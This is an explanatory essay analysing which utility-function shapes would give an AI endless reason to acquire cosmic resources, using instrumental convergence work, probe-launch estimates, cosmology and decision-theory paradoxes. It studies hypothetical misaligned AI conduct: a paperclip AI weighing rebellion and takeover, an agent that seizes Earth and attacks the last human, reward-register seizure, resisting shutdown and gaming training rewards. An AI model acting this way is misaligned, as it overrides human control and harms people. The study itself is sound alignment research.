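# Which AI Goals Give Endless Reason to Acquire Cosmic Resources

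## The question, and how many galaxies are at stake

Resource acquisition is the gathering of matter, energy, space and computing capacity by an AI system. Since the late 2000s, several writers have argued that nearly any goal gives a capable system some reason to gather more resources. The argument usually concerns resources on Earth, where people have claims on them. But billions of other galaxies are within physical reach and, as far as anyone can tell, have no owners. An AI able to travel to them could in principle take a great many. Whether it would have a reason to depends on the form of its goal, since an AI might gain as much from its billionth galaxy as from its first, or might have no use for anything beyond a few tonnes of steel.

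### Why resources help with most goals

Philosophers distinguish final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it pursues because they help with something else. For most people, money is an instrumental goal. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Omohundro (2007) argued that advanced AI systems would share certain instrumental goals almost regardless of their final ones. Omohundro called these "drives", tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted", and included among them the drive to acquire resources. In *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) gave the example of a chess-playing robot. More space, time, free energy and matter would help it pursue its chess goal, and that goal gives no weight to whoever loses those resources.

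In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) turned this into the instrumental convergence thesis. As first stated, it holds that attaining certain instrumental goals would raise an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. These instrumental goals include acquiring resources, self-preservation and better technology. Bostrom avoids the word "drive" because people can have good reason to do something, such as file a tax return, without having a drive to do it. A second thesis in the paper holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal, including counting the grains of sand on one beach or calculating digits of pi. If so, we can infer little about an AI's final goals from how capable it is.

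Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the case for AI as an existential threat needs a strong version of the convergence thesis, and that the leading defences fail to establish one. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) distinguishes three versions of the thesis by strength and finds that it is more likely to predict behaviour where agents can gain absolute or nearly absolute power. An AI free to launch probes at unclaimed galaxies would be close to that position. But the original thesis is only that resources help. Whether more resources still help an agent that already has a million galaxies depends on its particular goals.

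### The value of one more galaxy

That requires goals we can do arithmetic with. A utility function gives each outcome a number, and the agent prefers the option with the highest expected number (the average over possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities). Omohundro defends describing agents this way with a theorem from economics that an agent whose choices fit no utility function can lose resources for nothing. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles until the fuel runs out. Real machines may fall well short of the ideal, and we can use the arithmetic to predict their behavior only to the extent that they approach it.

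Suppose an AI's utility is the number of paperclips it makes, and that it can make 10⁴⁰ of them from an average galaxy. With g galaxies, its utility is 10⁴⁰ × g. Its goal is about paperclips, but knowing how many a galaxy yields lets us write it as a utility function over galaxies. This function is linear, because every galaxy adds the same amount. Now suppose a second AI assigns n paperclips a utility of √n, so its utility from g galaxies is 10²⁰ × √g. If we count each AI's first galaxy as one unit of utility, the first AI also gains one unit from every later galaxy, while the second gains 0.41 units from its second galaxy, 0.05 from its hundredth and about 0.0000035 from its twenty-billionth. Each of these gains is a marginal value, which is the utility that one more unit of a resource adds, given what the agent already has.

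A galaxy has direct value to both AIs as raw material for the thing their goal counts. It can also have indirect value if its resources help an AI achieve its goal in other ways. Bostrom mentions using them for computers that work out better plans, backup systems and perimeter defences. A galaxy might have only indirect value to an AI that cares only about its home planet, or to one that has already made the 32 paperclips its goal specifies.

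Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) modeled this case mathematically in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. Their universe consists of separate regions, and the agent's utility is a sum with one term for each region. The agent is indifferent to a region if that region's term stays the same whatever happens there. They define a "cheap lunch" as a course of action in one region that preserves the resources it draws on and yields new ones, much as solar panels can generate more energy than was used to make them. An agent can add a cheap lunch to its plan without losing utility, provided the plan has the starting resources to spare, and it gains if the new resources allow a better action elsewhere. So an agent's indifference to a region does not protect the region. But this result shows only that the agent does no worse by taking the resources. An agent with no further use for them could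 just as well leave them alone, and some goals may leave an agent in that position.

An AI with several uses for a galaxy would divide it among them. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) gives the rule that an agent should shift resources towards whichever use adds the most expected utility, until a little more would add the same amount in every use. The galaxy's marginal value is the expected utility it adds, directly and indirectly, when divided this way. An agent has reason to expand when this value exceeds the utility the agent gives up in pursuing the galaxy.

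If an agent uses up only resources of the kind it hopes to gain, the shape of its utility function hardly affects whether acquiring more is worthwhile. With a hundred galaxies, the square-root AI gains only about 0.05 units of utility from one more, but if the trip uses up a millionth of a galaxy, it loses only 0.00000005 units. Diminishing returns shrink the gain and the loss together, so a great deal depends on what the agent must give up to acquire a galaxy.

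### What a galaxy costs

Bostrom argues that an agent with mature technology and no serious rivals could acquire a large part of the universe using very little of its existing resources. It would need to launch only one working von Neumann probe, a spacecraft that builds copies of itself from the material it finds on arrival. The copies travel on and do the same, so the agent need not supply the material for later probes. He argues that expansion could therefore be worthwhile even if the resources gained had only slight marginal value, and that it could continue indefinitely under steeply diminishing returns because each addition also takes fewer and fewer resources. If probes instead take a lot of resources, expansion may not return what the agent invests, and an agent that starts late may find that others have already taken the galaxies.

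Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, estimate what the first launch would require. Their scheme sends probes from the solar system straight to every galaxy within range, with at most a few staging points on the way, instead of spreading from star to star. The energy comes from a Dyson swarm, a cloud of mirrors and collectors around the Sun, built with material from Mercury. Machines start with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface, mine rock, turn it into collectors in orbit, and use the extra power to mine faster. If each round of processing takes five years, they use up the whole planet in about 31 years. Fixed launchers such as coilguns then accelerate the probes, which need fuel only to brake.

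| How the probe brakes | Speed, as a share of light speed | Launch mass | Galaxies in range | Probes per galaxy | Launch time, 30-gram replicator | Launch time, 500-ton replicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 50% | 35 t | 116 million | 2 | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Nuclear fusion | 80% | 15 t | 762 million | 2 | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kg | 4.13 billion | 40 | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |
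| No rocket | 99% | 1 kg | 4.13 billion | 40 | 24 minutes | 754 years |

The replicator is the part that copies itself, and the launch masses are for the 30-gram version. Launch time is how long the swarm would take to supply the launch energy using its entire output. Six hours of the Sun's output is around 8 × 10³⁰ joules. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) puts the Milky Way's total output at 4 × 10³⁷ watts, so the galaxy emits that much energy in less than a millionth of a second.

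None of this machinery exists. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that people will eventually be able to do anything that nature does, and that machines can take over any task that people can perform. The 30-gram replicator relies on the first assumption (an acorn can weigh a gram, and it builds an oak). The 500-ton replicator comes from a much more conservative 1980 design. They also assume that the swarm turns a third of the sunlight into usable power and that the launchers waste no more than half of that power. Even if the resources required were a thousand times greater than these assumptions imply, they would still be small compared with a galaxy.

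Dust is a more serious worry, and Armstrong and Sandberg call it and rocket efficiency the weakest parts of the design. At 99% of light speed, a grain of about a billionth of a gram destroys an unshielded probe, so they send forty to each galaxy. The number needed grows exponentially with the density of dust. By their formula, ten times as much dangerous dust would raise it from about 31 to more than 700 trillion, and they accept that travel beyond our own group of galaxies would then become problematic. At 50% or 80% of light speed, the formula gives fewer than two probes per galaxy, or at most about a thousand with ten times the dust. So thick dust seems to limit how fast probes can travel rather than stop them entirely, though most galaxies are out of range at low speeds.

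Expansion can also have drawbacks besides the matter and energy it uses. Bostrom lists reasons for an agent to leave a technology undeveloped, among them a final goal that rules it out, a binding commitment to others, and fear for the agent's own stability. Ord raises the risk that a civilisation's values drift over billions of years until something quite different is using its resources for quite different ends. Sending probes directly to their targets reduces this risk, because two or three generations of copies are then enough to reach every star, but does not eliminate it. Probes that use less matter and energy would not reduce these drawbacks.

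### How many galaxies, and for how long

The usual estimate of what is at stake is 20 billion galaxies, a figure *No Easy Eutopia* (Forethought, 2025) also uses. The estimate follows from the expansion of space, which is accelerating. More distant galaxies recede from us faster, and light that leaves Earth today will never reach a galaxy that is now more than 16.5 billion light years away. Ord calls the sphere inside that limit the affectable universe. Multiplying its volume by an estimated density of galaxies gives about 17.5 billion, which Ord rounds up to 20 billion because the density is uncertain. By Ord's figures, the affectable universe holds less than 5% of the galaxies we can observe, far short of the large portion of the observable universe that Bostrom wrote of colonising.

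Slower ships reach fewer galaxies, because the reachable volume falls with the cube of the speed. Ships with a top speed of a tenth of light speed could reach a thousandth as much matter as ships at light speed, or about 20 million galaxies. Ord assumes that ships keep up their speed, for instance by stopping and setting off again. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that probes coast, so the expansion of space gradually slows them. They also count only bright galaxies. These two differences explain most of the gap between their estimate of 4 billion galaxies and Ord's 20 billion.

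A probe or signal could still return to Earth from within a smaller sphere, of half the radius, which contains around 2 billion galaxies. An AI that wants galaxies as material could use all 20 billion, but one that wants them as a means to something on Earth could use only about a tenth of them, because by the time a probe reaches the others, nothing it does there can ever affect Earth.

Both spheres are shrinking. Light that sets out next year will get slightly less far, relative to the galaxies, than light that sets out now, and about three galaxies pass permanently out of reach each year. They remain visible because their old light is still arriving. According to the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025), most of the galaxies in long-exposure photographs of the distant universe, such as the Hubble Deep Field, are already out of reach. The proportion lost is small, at one part in 5 billion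 a year, 1% in 50 million years and about 20% in a billion years. After about 150 billion years, only the 55 galaxies of our Local Group will still be within reach. Ord sees little reason to rush, because waiting a year makes up for the loss if it improves the speed of the ships or their chance of success by one part in 5 billion. The permanent loss is a reason to leave eventually, but a very weak reason to leave this year unless someone else might get there first.

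All these distances assume that dark energy, the unknown cause of the acceleration, keeps a constant density. That assumption is less secure now than when Ord wrote. Results from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), a survey that measures the history of cosmic expansion, favor dark energy that changes over time. *Cosmographic Footprints of Dynamical Dark Energy* (2025) puts the strength of this preference at 2.8 to 4.2 standard deviations, depending on which datasets are combined. In *Evolving dark energy after DESI*, Gialamas (2026) fitted one simple model of changing dark energy and found a 93.8% probability, given the chosen data and starting assumptions, that the expansion will eventually reverse and the universe collapse. Then there would be no fixed distance beyond which galaxies are unreachable. How many galaxies an agent could reach, and how long it could use them, would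 depend on when the collapse came. The figure of twenty billion is for the standard model, and it could be much higher or lower under a different cosmology.

### Sign and size

If probes take as few resources as these estimates suggest, a very small marginal value is enough to make expansion worthwhile. For many goals, then, whether the agent expands depends on whether the marginal value is above zero. Its size matters when expansion competes with something else the agent cares about or carries a risk. For example, if the marginal value is small enough, a slight chance that the probes rebel could outweigh it and make expansion not worthwhile.

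By Forethought's definition, one future is more than twice as good as another if a 50% chance of the first and a 50% chance of extinction is better than getting the second for certain. Imagine two AIs with one galaxy each. Each can try for all 20 billion, at some risk of ending up with nothing, which has a utility of zero. The linear AI should try even if its chance of success is only slightly better than one in 20 billion. The other AI already gets all but a millionth of its maximum possible utility from its first galaxy, so it should refuse any risk of losing everything above one in a million. Both would send probes if doing so took no resources and carried no risk. But suppose a treaty would cut each AI's risk of losing everything by two in a million if it stayed out of other galaxies. The other AI would sign and give up every galaxy except its own, while the linear AI would give up at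 most about 40,000 galaxies for the same protection.

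## Goals whose value rises in proportion to resources, or faster

A linear goal gives g galaxies a utility of a + k × g, where k is positive, so each galaxy adds k. The values of a and k don't affect the agent's preferences, because shifting or rescaling every utility leaves its ranking of gambles unchanged. The agent is risk-neutral in resources, meaning that it ranks gambles only by the average number of galaxies each would bring.

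### Why some goals are linear

Linear goals arise when each parcel of resources adds value independently of the rest, a property called separability. Forethought holds that linear views, and only linear views, are separable in resources at large scales. If the value of what an agent does in one galaxy does not depend on what other galaxies contain, that galaxy is worth as much to an agent with a billion others as to an agent with none. If the agent also does not care which galaxy it uses, and galaxies are much alike, each one adds the same amount. Without this impartiality, a separable goal need not be linear. For example, the agent that Benson-Tilsen and Soares modeled has a separable utility function but can be indifferent to every region except one.

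The qualifier "at large scales" is needed because small parcels of resources may not be independent. For example, half a planet might not support half a civilization. But for any linear goal, some arrangement of matter yields the most utility per unit of resources, and the agent does best by making as many copies of that arrangement as it can. Forethought suggests that the arrangement might be as large as a planet that lasts for an epoch, or as small as a computer the size of a sugar cube running a brief experience of bliss. A galaxy could hold many copies of either.

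The paperclip AI's goal is linear because each paperclip counts the same, wherever it is and however many others exist. Total utilitarianism, the moral view that more total wellbeing makes an outcome better, is linear too. As Beckstead and Thomas note in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (2023), its most natural reading makes improving n lives n times as good as improving one, and the total view also puts no limit on the value of creating good lives. If each galaxy can support the same number of good lives, value rises in proportion to the number of galaxies. This is also true of critical-level views, which count only the wellbeing in each life above some threshold and subtract any shortfall. An agent with this kind of view might create fewer and better lives in each galaxy, but each additional galaxy would still add the same value.

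An agent can value the total number of paperclips or lives without having a linear goal. The square-root AI counts paperclips, but its utility grows more slowly than their number. Beckstead and Thomas point out that an agent's utility can level off even if the value of outcomes does not, which makes the agent risk-averse about value itself. So a total utilitarian has a linear goal only if it is also risk-neutral about value.

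### What a linear agent turns down

According to Forethought's figures, if value is linear in resources, an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the attainable value, assuming that nobody else would put the other galaxies to very good use. An AI that turned only the Milky Way into paperclips would make the same fraction of the paperclips it could have made. With 19 billion galaxies it would still be 5% short of the maximum, and each of the remaining billion would add as many paperclips as the first.

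A linear agent cares as much about the yield from each galaxy as about the number of galaxies it reaches. Raising the yield by 1% is worth 200 million galaxies to it. The expansion of space takes about 50 million years to put that many out of reach. So the agent may have good reason to delay expanding while it improves the yield, but it would never prefer to stop.

Linearity has more striking effects when there is risk. Forethought compares a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion free and happy people, confined to our solar system, with a gamble that offers a 0.001% chance of a near-best future and extinction otherwise. The affectable universe has about 10²² stars. If each could support as much value as the Sun, the gamble's expected value would be roughly 10¹⁷ such utopias, and a linear agent would take it. Forethought calls this apparent fanaticism one motive for thinking that value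 has an upper limit.

The same arithmetic makes a linear AI very hard to bargain with. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) gives the example of a misaligned AI that wants paperclips and thinks it has a 50% chance of taking over the universe if it rebels. It would turn down any sure offer of less than half the universe. People might be unwilling to give more than that, since most of the universe would then go to paperclips, and an AI with so many resources could soon be in a good position to seize the rest. The AI might also doubt that people would keep their promise. If it thought the chance of this was 51%, people would have to offer at least 98% of the universe, and if it thought the chance was below 50%, no offer would be large enough. Small offers might satisfy a sufficiently risk-averse AI, but a linear one with even a one in a million chance of success would want 20,000 galaxies.

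These results depend on resources converting into paperclips at a constant rate. But large factories are often more productive for their size than small ones. If that remained true at the scale of galaxies, an AI whose goal is linear in paperclips would gain more from each galaxy than from the one before.

### Goals that rise faster

A utility function with this shape is convex. The table compares two convex functions with the linear one and with the square root, which is concave.

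| Utility of g galaxies | Utility added by the 20-billionth galaxy, if the first adds one unit | Sure offer as good as a 50% chance of all 20 billion |
|---|---|---|
| √g | 0.0000035 | 5 billion |
| g | 1 | 10 billion |
| g² | about 40 billion | about 14.1 billion |
| 2ᵍ | a number with about 6 billion digits | 19,999,999,999 |

The last row describes an exponential agent, whose utility doubles with each extra unit. It would turn down a guaranteed offer of all but two galaxies for a coin toss between all of them and none. In *All About Concave and Convex Agents*, Yass suggests that such a goal could arise in an AI that wants a large reward and has taken control of the memory that records it. Each additional bit of memory doubles the largest number the AI can store.

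Yass tells a story about an agent of this kind that has taken over the Earth and settled space around it, except for one townhouse, where the last human lives with a bomb that would destroy the accessible universe. The townhouse's land is a minute fraction of the agent's holdings, and the best plan for seizing it would work one time in 80 billion. The agent attacks, and the bomb goes off. Attacking was the right choice by the agent's own utility function, because thirty-seven extra doublings are enough to outweigh odds of one in 80 billion, and the land would have provided vastly more.

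One reader commented that the human could have offered the agent a lottery instead, with a slightly better chance of getting the townhouse and an agreement to shut down if it lost. The agent would prefer this to attacking, and would almost certainly end up shutting down. But whoever lost the draw would have no further reason to honor the agreement. So it may be possible to trade with a convex agent, but it would give up a large guaranteed gain for a small chance of something enormous.

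Other commenters object, more basically, that convex agents will gamble themselves out of existence. An agent that stakes everything on each of twenty fair coin tosses has less than a one in a million chance of having anything left. On this view, a more intelligent convex agent would ruin itself more efficiently, and we should hardly ever expect to meet a powerful one.

Several replies limit the objection. An agent can usually play a lottery only if someone else has something to stake. Once it owns everything, nobody is left to bet with, so a convex agent might concentrate on maximizing its chance of getting there. It might also act as though resources were bounded, for instance because it thinks the universe is probably bounded. Yass adds that chances to gain a lot by risking one's life may be uncommon, and that a lone superintelligence with many copies of itself would find it hard to risk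 its life at all. But Yass concedes that the agent in the story would probably not have survived its early days, when it would have taken wild risks to start settling space a little sooner.

If the objection is right, few convex agents will ever own many galaxies, but they will still have reason to want more, and that reason grows with every galaxy they acquire. Convexity changes how they would try to acquire them. By Armstrong and Sandberg's estimates, probes at 99% of light speed could reach about 36 times as many galaxies as probes at 50%. If agents can make only one attempt, a linear agent should choose the fast probes when they are at least 2.8% as likely to work as the slow ones. An exponential agent should, for practical purposes, choose them however unlikely they are to work.

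### Physical limits

Linear and convex functions are called unbounded because they have no ceiling, but the value an agent can attain may be limited. Sandberg and Manheim (2021) argue in *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?* that it is, unless current physics is wrong in fairly fundamental ways.

Their argument begins with economic growth, which at 2% a year would make the world economy 10⁸⁶⁰ times its present size in 100,000 years, about the time it would take to settle the Milky Way. If people instead settled the galaxy instantly, turned its entire mass into human beings, and had each of them produce a million dollars of value a year, the total over the same period would amount to an annual return of only 0.08% on everything humanity could invest today. Nothing travels faster than light, so the resources within reach grow at most with the cube of time, and any steady exponential growth must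 eventually outpace them. Under the standard cosmology, the accelerating expansion of space also makes the total resources within reach finite.

Better uses of matter do not remove the limit, since a finite region with finite mass can be in only finitely many distinguishable states. One of these must be the best, however an agent ranks them. Sandberg and Manheim estimate that the volume of space accessible within 100,000 years could store at most 10¹³⁴ bits. An AI that wanted the largest possible number in its reward register could therefore reach one with about 3 × 10¹³³ digits. (A more compact notation could represent larger numbers, but only by giving up the ability to store some smaller ones exactly.)

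A limit of this kind differs from a bounded goal. An agent with a bounded goal may gain almost nothing from more galaxies while billions are still available. A linear agent in a finite universe gains as much from the last available galaxy as from any other. For the AI with the reward register, the last bit of memory adds about as much as all the earlier ones combined. If Sandberg and Manheim are right, marginal value stays positive up to the physical limit, and the agent's reason to acquire galaxies is endless only in the sense that it lasts as long as the supply.

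Sandberg and Manheim accept that they cannot rule out errors in the physics. They argue that new theories usually refine old ones and that past discoveries have tended to tighten physical limits, as relativity did for speed. This makes it unlikely that infinite resources are available. But an agent that maximizes expected utility has to weigh unlikely possibilities too, and if its utility has no ceiling, they may matter more than everything else.

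### When expected utility has no finite value

The classic illustration is the St Petersburg gamble. Someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, and the agent receives two galaxies if this happens on the first toss, four if on the second, eight if on the third, and so on. The chance halves as the prize doubles, so each possibility adds one galaxy to the expected total, which is therefore infinite. An agent that values galaxies linearly should prefer the gamble to any guaranteed number of galaxies. When the prizes are in dollars, few people would pay more than $20 to play, according to *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024). Daniel Bernoulli proposed in 1738 that people value money logarithmically, which makes the expected utility finite. But larger prizes can make it infinite again, for this or any other utility function without an upper limit.

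A firm physical limit would solve the problem, but only if the agent were certain of it. If there are only 20 billion galaxies to win, the prizes stop growing after the 34th toss, and the gamble is worth about 35 galaxies.

An agent may be unable to compare its options if it gives some positive probability to every environment a computer program could generate. De Blanc (2009) considers such an agent in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*. Longer programs typically get lower probabilities, but the largest number a program can produce grows with the program's length faster than any computable function. De Blanc uses this to construct a series of environments whose utilities rise faster than their probabilities fall, so that infinitely many of them each contribute at least one unit to expected utility. If the agent's utility function is computable and has no upper limit, the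 expected utility of every policy is then infinite or undefined, and the agent cannot rank a plan to settle 20 billion galaxies above a plan to settle none. An earlier paper, *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007), reached the similar result that a computable utility function has convergent expected utilities if and only if it is bounded.

De Blanc's proof assumes that utility depends on the agent's perceptions, which De Blanc calls perhaps the most questionable assumption in the paper. Such an agent is like a person who cares about their perception of their family instead of about their family. The AI with the reward register may fit the assumption, but an AI that wants real paperclips does not. Even so, if the paperclip AI gives some probability to every universe a program could describe, the number of paperclips at stake could grow in much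 the same way. De Blanc suggests that the agent could consider fewer hypotheses or have an uncomputable utility function, but thinks the simplest solution may be a bounded utility function.

Sandberg and Manheim would exclude extremely small probabilities. They imagine Robert, who assigns a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to receiving 100 billion dollars. No bank statement or newspaper report could convince him that the money had arrived, so they find it absurd for him to prefer this chance to a sure dollar. More generally, they propose that a probability is meaningless for decisions if no possible evidence could overcome it. This seems more persuasive for Robert than for a paperclip AI, which wants paperclips to exist whether or not it can ever confirm that they do. The cutoff is also so low, about one in e to the power 10¹²³, that the sum might be finite but still dominated by very remote possibilities.

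Giving up expected utility would not be enough either. Beckstead and Thomas consider a series of trades, each of which multiplies the prize by ten and cuts the chance of getting it by 0.1%. Each trade looks good, but after 50,000 of them the chance of getting anything is below one in 10²¹. They prove that any theory of value must be reckless, timid or non-transitive. A reckless theory ranks a tiny chance of a large enough prize above any sure thing. A timid theory sometimes ranks a prize above a slightly less likely one, however much larger the second prize is. A non-transitive theory can rank A above B, and B above C, without ranking A above C. For an agent that maximizes expected value, being reckless is the same as having no upper limit on value.

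With only 20 billion galaxies available, a linear agent that started with one would make eleven trades and stop, with a 98.9% chance of having them all. Without a limit, it would never stop. Beckstead and Thomas show that reckless theories also conflict with very plausible principles. Suppose an agent has one St Petersburg gamble and could exchange it for another, independent one. Any prize it wins from the first will be finite, so it would then wish it had the second, even though both gambles offer the same prizes at the same odds and neither is better beforehand.

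One response is to blame the theory rather than the agent. *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024), a reply to Beckstead and Thomas, argues that we can sometimes set formal decision theory aside without being irrational, and that it breaks down when values are huge. That may be good advice for people, but we still wouldn't know what an AI with an unbounded goal would do where the theory breaks down.

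More recent work solves part of the problem. AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideal agent that considers every computable environment and chooses the policy with the highest expected reward. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends AIXI to other utility functions and proves that a best policy exists if the utility function is continuous. Roughly, this means that later events can change the total utility less and less as the agent's history grows longer. A linear goal does not meet this condition if the agent could go on acquiring galaxies forever.

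Wyeth and Hutter also give an example in which no policy is best even though utility never exceeds one. The agent can claim a single reward, worth 1 − 1/t if it does so at step t. It should claim the reward eventually, but it would always do better to wait one more step. An AI that could expand forever, but had to stop expanding before it could make any paperclips, would face much the same problem. It would always have a reason to take another galaxy, and if it always acted on that reason, it would never make a paperclip. In a finite universe, the problem would end when the galaxies ran out.

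Ord (2025), in *Evaluating the Infinite*, tries to keep utility unbounded and make infinite totals comparable. Ord objects that a ceiling on utility changes our values even in finite cases, because we could no longer hold that an extra happy life is equally good however many others there are. Ord instead uses the hyperreals, a number system that contains many different infinite numbers, and treats the sequence of a growing sum's partial sums as a number rather than calling the sum simply infinite. The St Petersburg gamble then has a definite infinite value, and a 50% chance of playing it is worth half as much.

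The method has gaps, and Ord lists several. The value of the gamble depends on the order in which one adds up the possibilities, and some sums with both positive and negative terms have no definite sign. But raising a single term by 7 always raises the total by exactly 7. So if two plans differ only in that one yields an extra galaxy in some possible outcome, that plan is better, even when both have infinite expected utility. Beckstead and Thomas defend the principle that if one option turns out at least as well as another whatever happens, it is at least as good. This supports a similar conclusion without any sums.

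The claim that one more galaxy adds value is therefore strongest when the galaxy takes nothing away from the agent's other projects. It is much harder to say what an agent with an unbounded goal would give up for another galaxy. Beckstead and Thomas show that reckless agents, under weak further assumptions, prefer any chance of an infinite payoff to any certain finite payoff, and Ord's method does not prevent this. An agent that saw even a slight chance of getting infinite resources might give up all 20 billion galaxies to improve that chance, though it might well want the galaxies first to help with the search.

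## Logarithmic goals and goals with an upper limit

The square-root AI gains less from each galaxy than from the one before, but its utility can still grow without limit. Other concave goals level off much sooner. One family of utility functions covers most of the range:

u = (g^(1−c) − 1) / (1 − c)

Here g is the number of galaxies the agent has, and c is a constant that sets how sharply the curve bends. With c = 0 the function is linear, and with c = ½ it ranks gambles exactly as the square root does. At c = 1 the formula would divide zero by zero, so the function is defined there as the natural logarithm of g, which the formula approaches as c approaches 1. Negative values of c give convex functions.

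The marginal value is the slope of the utility curve, g^(−c). This slope is positive for every c and every g, so another galaxy always adds some utility. When c is above zero, the slope shrinks as g grows, and how fast it shrinks determines whether utility has an upper limit. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … eventually passes any number, whereas 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never reaches 1.65. Similarly, utility has no limit if c is 1 or less, and never exceeds 1/(c − 1) if c is more than 1.

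| c | Ranks gambles like | Ceiling | Marginal value at 20 billion galaxies, if it is 1 at one galaxy | Sure offer as good as an even chance of one galaxy or all 20 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | g | none | 1 | 10 billion |
| ½ | √g | none | 0.000007 | 5 billion |
| 1 | ln g | none | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 141,000 |
| 2 | −1/g | 1 | 2.5 × 10⁻²¹ | 2 |
| 3 | −1/g² | ½ | 1.25 × 10⁻³¹ | 1.4 |

(Measured against the whole of the first galaxy, instead of the slope at one galaxy, the square-root figure is half as large.)

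An upper limit on utility can be too high to have much effect on an agent's behavior. With c = 1.01, utility cannot exceed 100, but acquiring all 20 billion galaxies would bring the agent only to 21, and it would behave almost exactly like a logarithmic agent.

Economists say that agents in this family have constant relative risk aversion, which means that their attitude to a gamble that multiplies their resources does not depend on how much they already have. For example, whether it has one galaxy or a billion, an agent with c = 1 accepts a gamble that will either double or halve its holdings if the chance of doubling is above a half. An agent with c = 2 accepts if that chance is above two thirds.

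Without uncertainty, c would make no difference, because every function in the family ranks more galaxies above fewer. Forethought warns against inferring more from diminishing marginal utility than how an agent chooses between gambles. If the step from $10 to $11 adds more utility than the step from $1,000 to $1,001, the agent prefers a coin toss between $11 and $1,000 to one between $10 and $1,001, but this doesn't show how hard it will work for either dollar. Rich people put less effort into earning a dollar because they dislike effort, and an AI may not dislike it. A logarithmic AI with 19 billion galaxies could therefore pursue the next one as diligently as it pursued its second, provided the pursuit did not threaten the galaxies it had or anything else it valued.

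### The logarithm

For a logarithmic agent, every doubling adds the same utility, 0.69 units. Going from one galaxy to two adds as much as going from 10 billion to 20 billion. Going from one galaxy to 20 billion takes about 34 doublings, and the last single galaxy adds about 5 × 10⁻¹¹ units. An even gamble between one galaxy and all 20 billion is worth the same to the agent as a guaranteed 141,000 galaxies, because 141,000 is about 17 doublings from either end.

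A logarithmic agent has a substantial reason to expand, but most of that reason is gone long before it has acquired all the galaxies it can reach. If it were limited to a tenth of light speed, it would lose access to 99.9% of those galaxies but miss only ten doublings out of 34, whereas a linear agent would lose 99.9% of the value.

A logarithmic agent would also choose its probes differently from a linear one. Suppose it has one galaxy, can make only one attempt and keeps its galaxy if the attempt fails. On Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, probes at 50% of light speed would bring about 27 doublings and probes at 99% about 32. The logarithmic agent should choose the fast probes only if they are at least 84% as likely to work as the slow ones, whereas 2.8% is enough for a linear agent. An agent with c = 2 gets nearly all the utility it can ever have from either fleet, so it should choose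 the more reliable one, almost regardless of speed.

As g approaches zero, ln g falls without limit, and so does every function in the family with c of 1 or more. No gain could then make up for even the slightest chance of ending with nothing. Every plan carries some such chance, including staying at home, so the agent would have no way to choose between them. One remedy is to use ln(1 + g), which is zero when the agent has nothing and is close to ln g when it has many galaxies.

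Another is to assume that the agent always keeps something, and then the amount matters a good deal. If the affectable universe has about 10²² stars, there are some 500 billion per galaxy. From one star to one galaxy is about 39 doublings, and from one galaxy to all of them is another 34. An AI that starts with only the solar system would therefore find a little under half of its possible gains outside the Milky Way. And if failure would leave it with a single star, an even gamble for the whole universe is worth only a fifth of a galaxy to it. If it already had a galaxy, it would decline. (An agent that also counts what exists regardless of its actions may be much closer to linear, since a large background can straighten the curve.)

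### Why gains might shrink

*All About Concave and Convex Agents* gives a general reason to expect concavity. An agent uses its resources on the best projects available, and these tend to run out as it completes them, so each further batch of resources goes to something a little less worthwhile. Yass thinks this should make most agents in natural environments concave, and that evolution seems to have produced concave agents.

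Yass is less sure about AI. Diminishing returns mean that a system in training gets little extra reward for improvements beyond its first easy successes. Its designers might compensate by making late improvements count for more, which would push its utility function towards convexity. A commenter on the essay doubts that this would go far enough to make the function convex, partly because a system might learn to put off finding solutions if late ones earned much more reward.

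The argument that returns diminish as projects run out seems strongest on a single planet, which has only so many diseases to cure or rivers to dam. It is weaker for galaxies, since an agent can repeat a project such as making paperclips in each one. At that scale, diminishing returns would have to come mainly from the goal itself, as when an AI cares less about each additional paperclip.

Human preferences seem to be of this kind. In *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, a 2011 talk on joint work with Carl Shulman, Salamon cites a question from Posner. Would you rather be certain of a happy life in the United States, or have a 10% chance of a superhuman existence lasting a googol (10¹⁰⁰) years? Most people apparently choose the happy life. Salamon would not, but suggests that almost anyone would if the chance of the superhuman existence were one in 10²⁰.

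In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) compare ways of dividing cosmic resources between humans and "super-beneficiaries", digital minds with stronger morally relevant interests than ours. Suppose the super-beneficiaries get 99.99% and humans get 0.01%. By total utilitarian standards, this split is about 99.99% as good as giving the super-beneficiaries everything. They suggest that ordinary humans might find the same split at least 90% as desirable as having everything themselves.

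A share of 0.01% is about 2 million galaxies. A logarithmic agent that starts with one galaxy and gets this share achieves 21 of the 34 available doublings, or 61% of the possible gain. One that starts with one star achieves 82%. For an agent that starts with one galaxy to achieve 90%, c would have to be about 1.14. So if Bostrom and Shulman are right about ordinary humans, the value we place on resources probably levels off a little faster than the logarithm, and the last 99.99% of the universe is worth rather little to us.

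### Smooth ceilings and hard caps

Functions in the power family with c above 1 approach their ceilings quite slowly. With c = 2, the shortfall after g galaxies is 1/g, so the agent must double its holdings to halve what is missing. A different function gets there much faster:

u = 1 − e^(−g/k)

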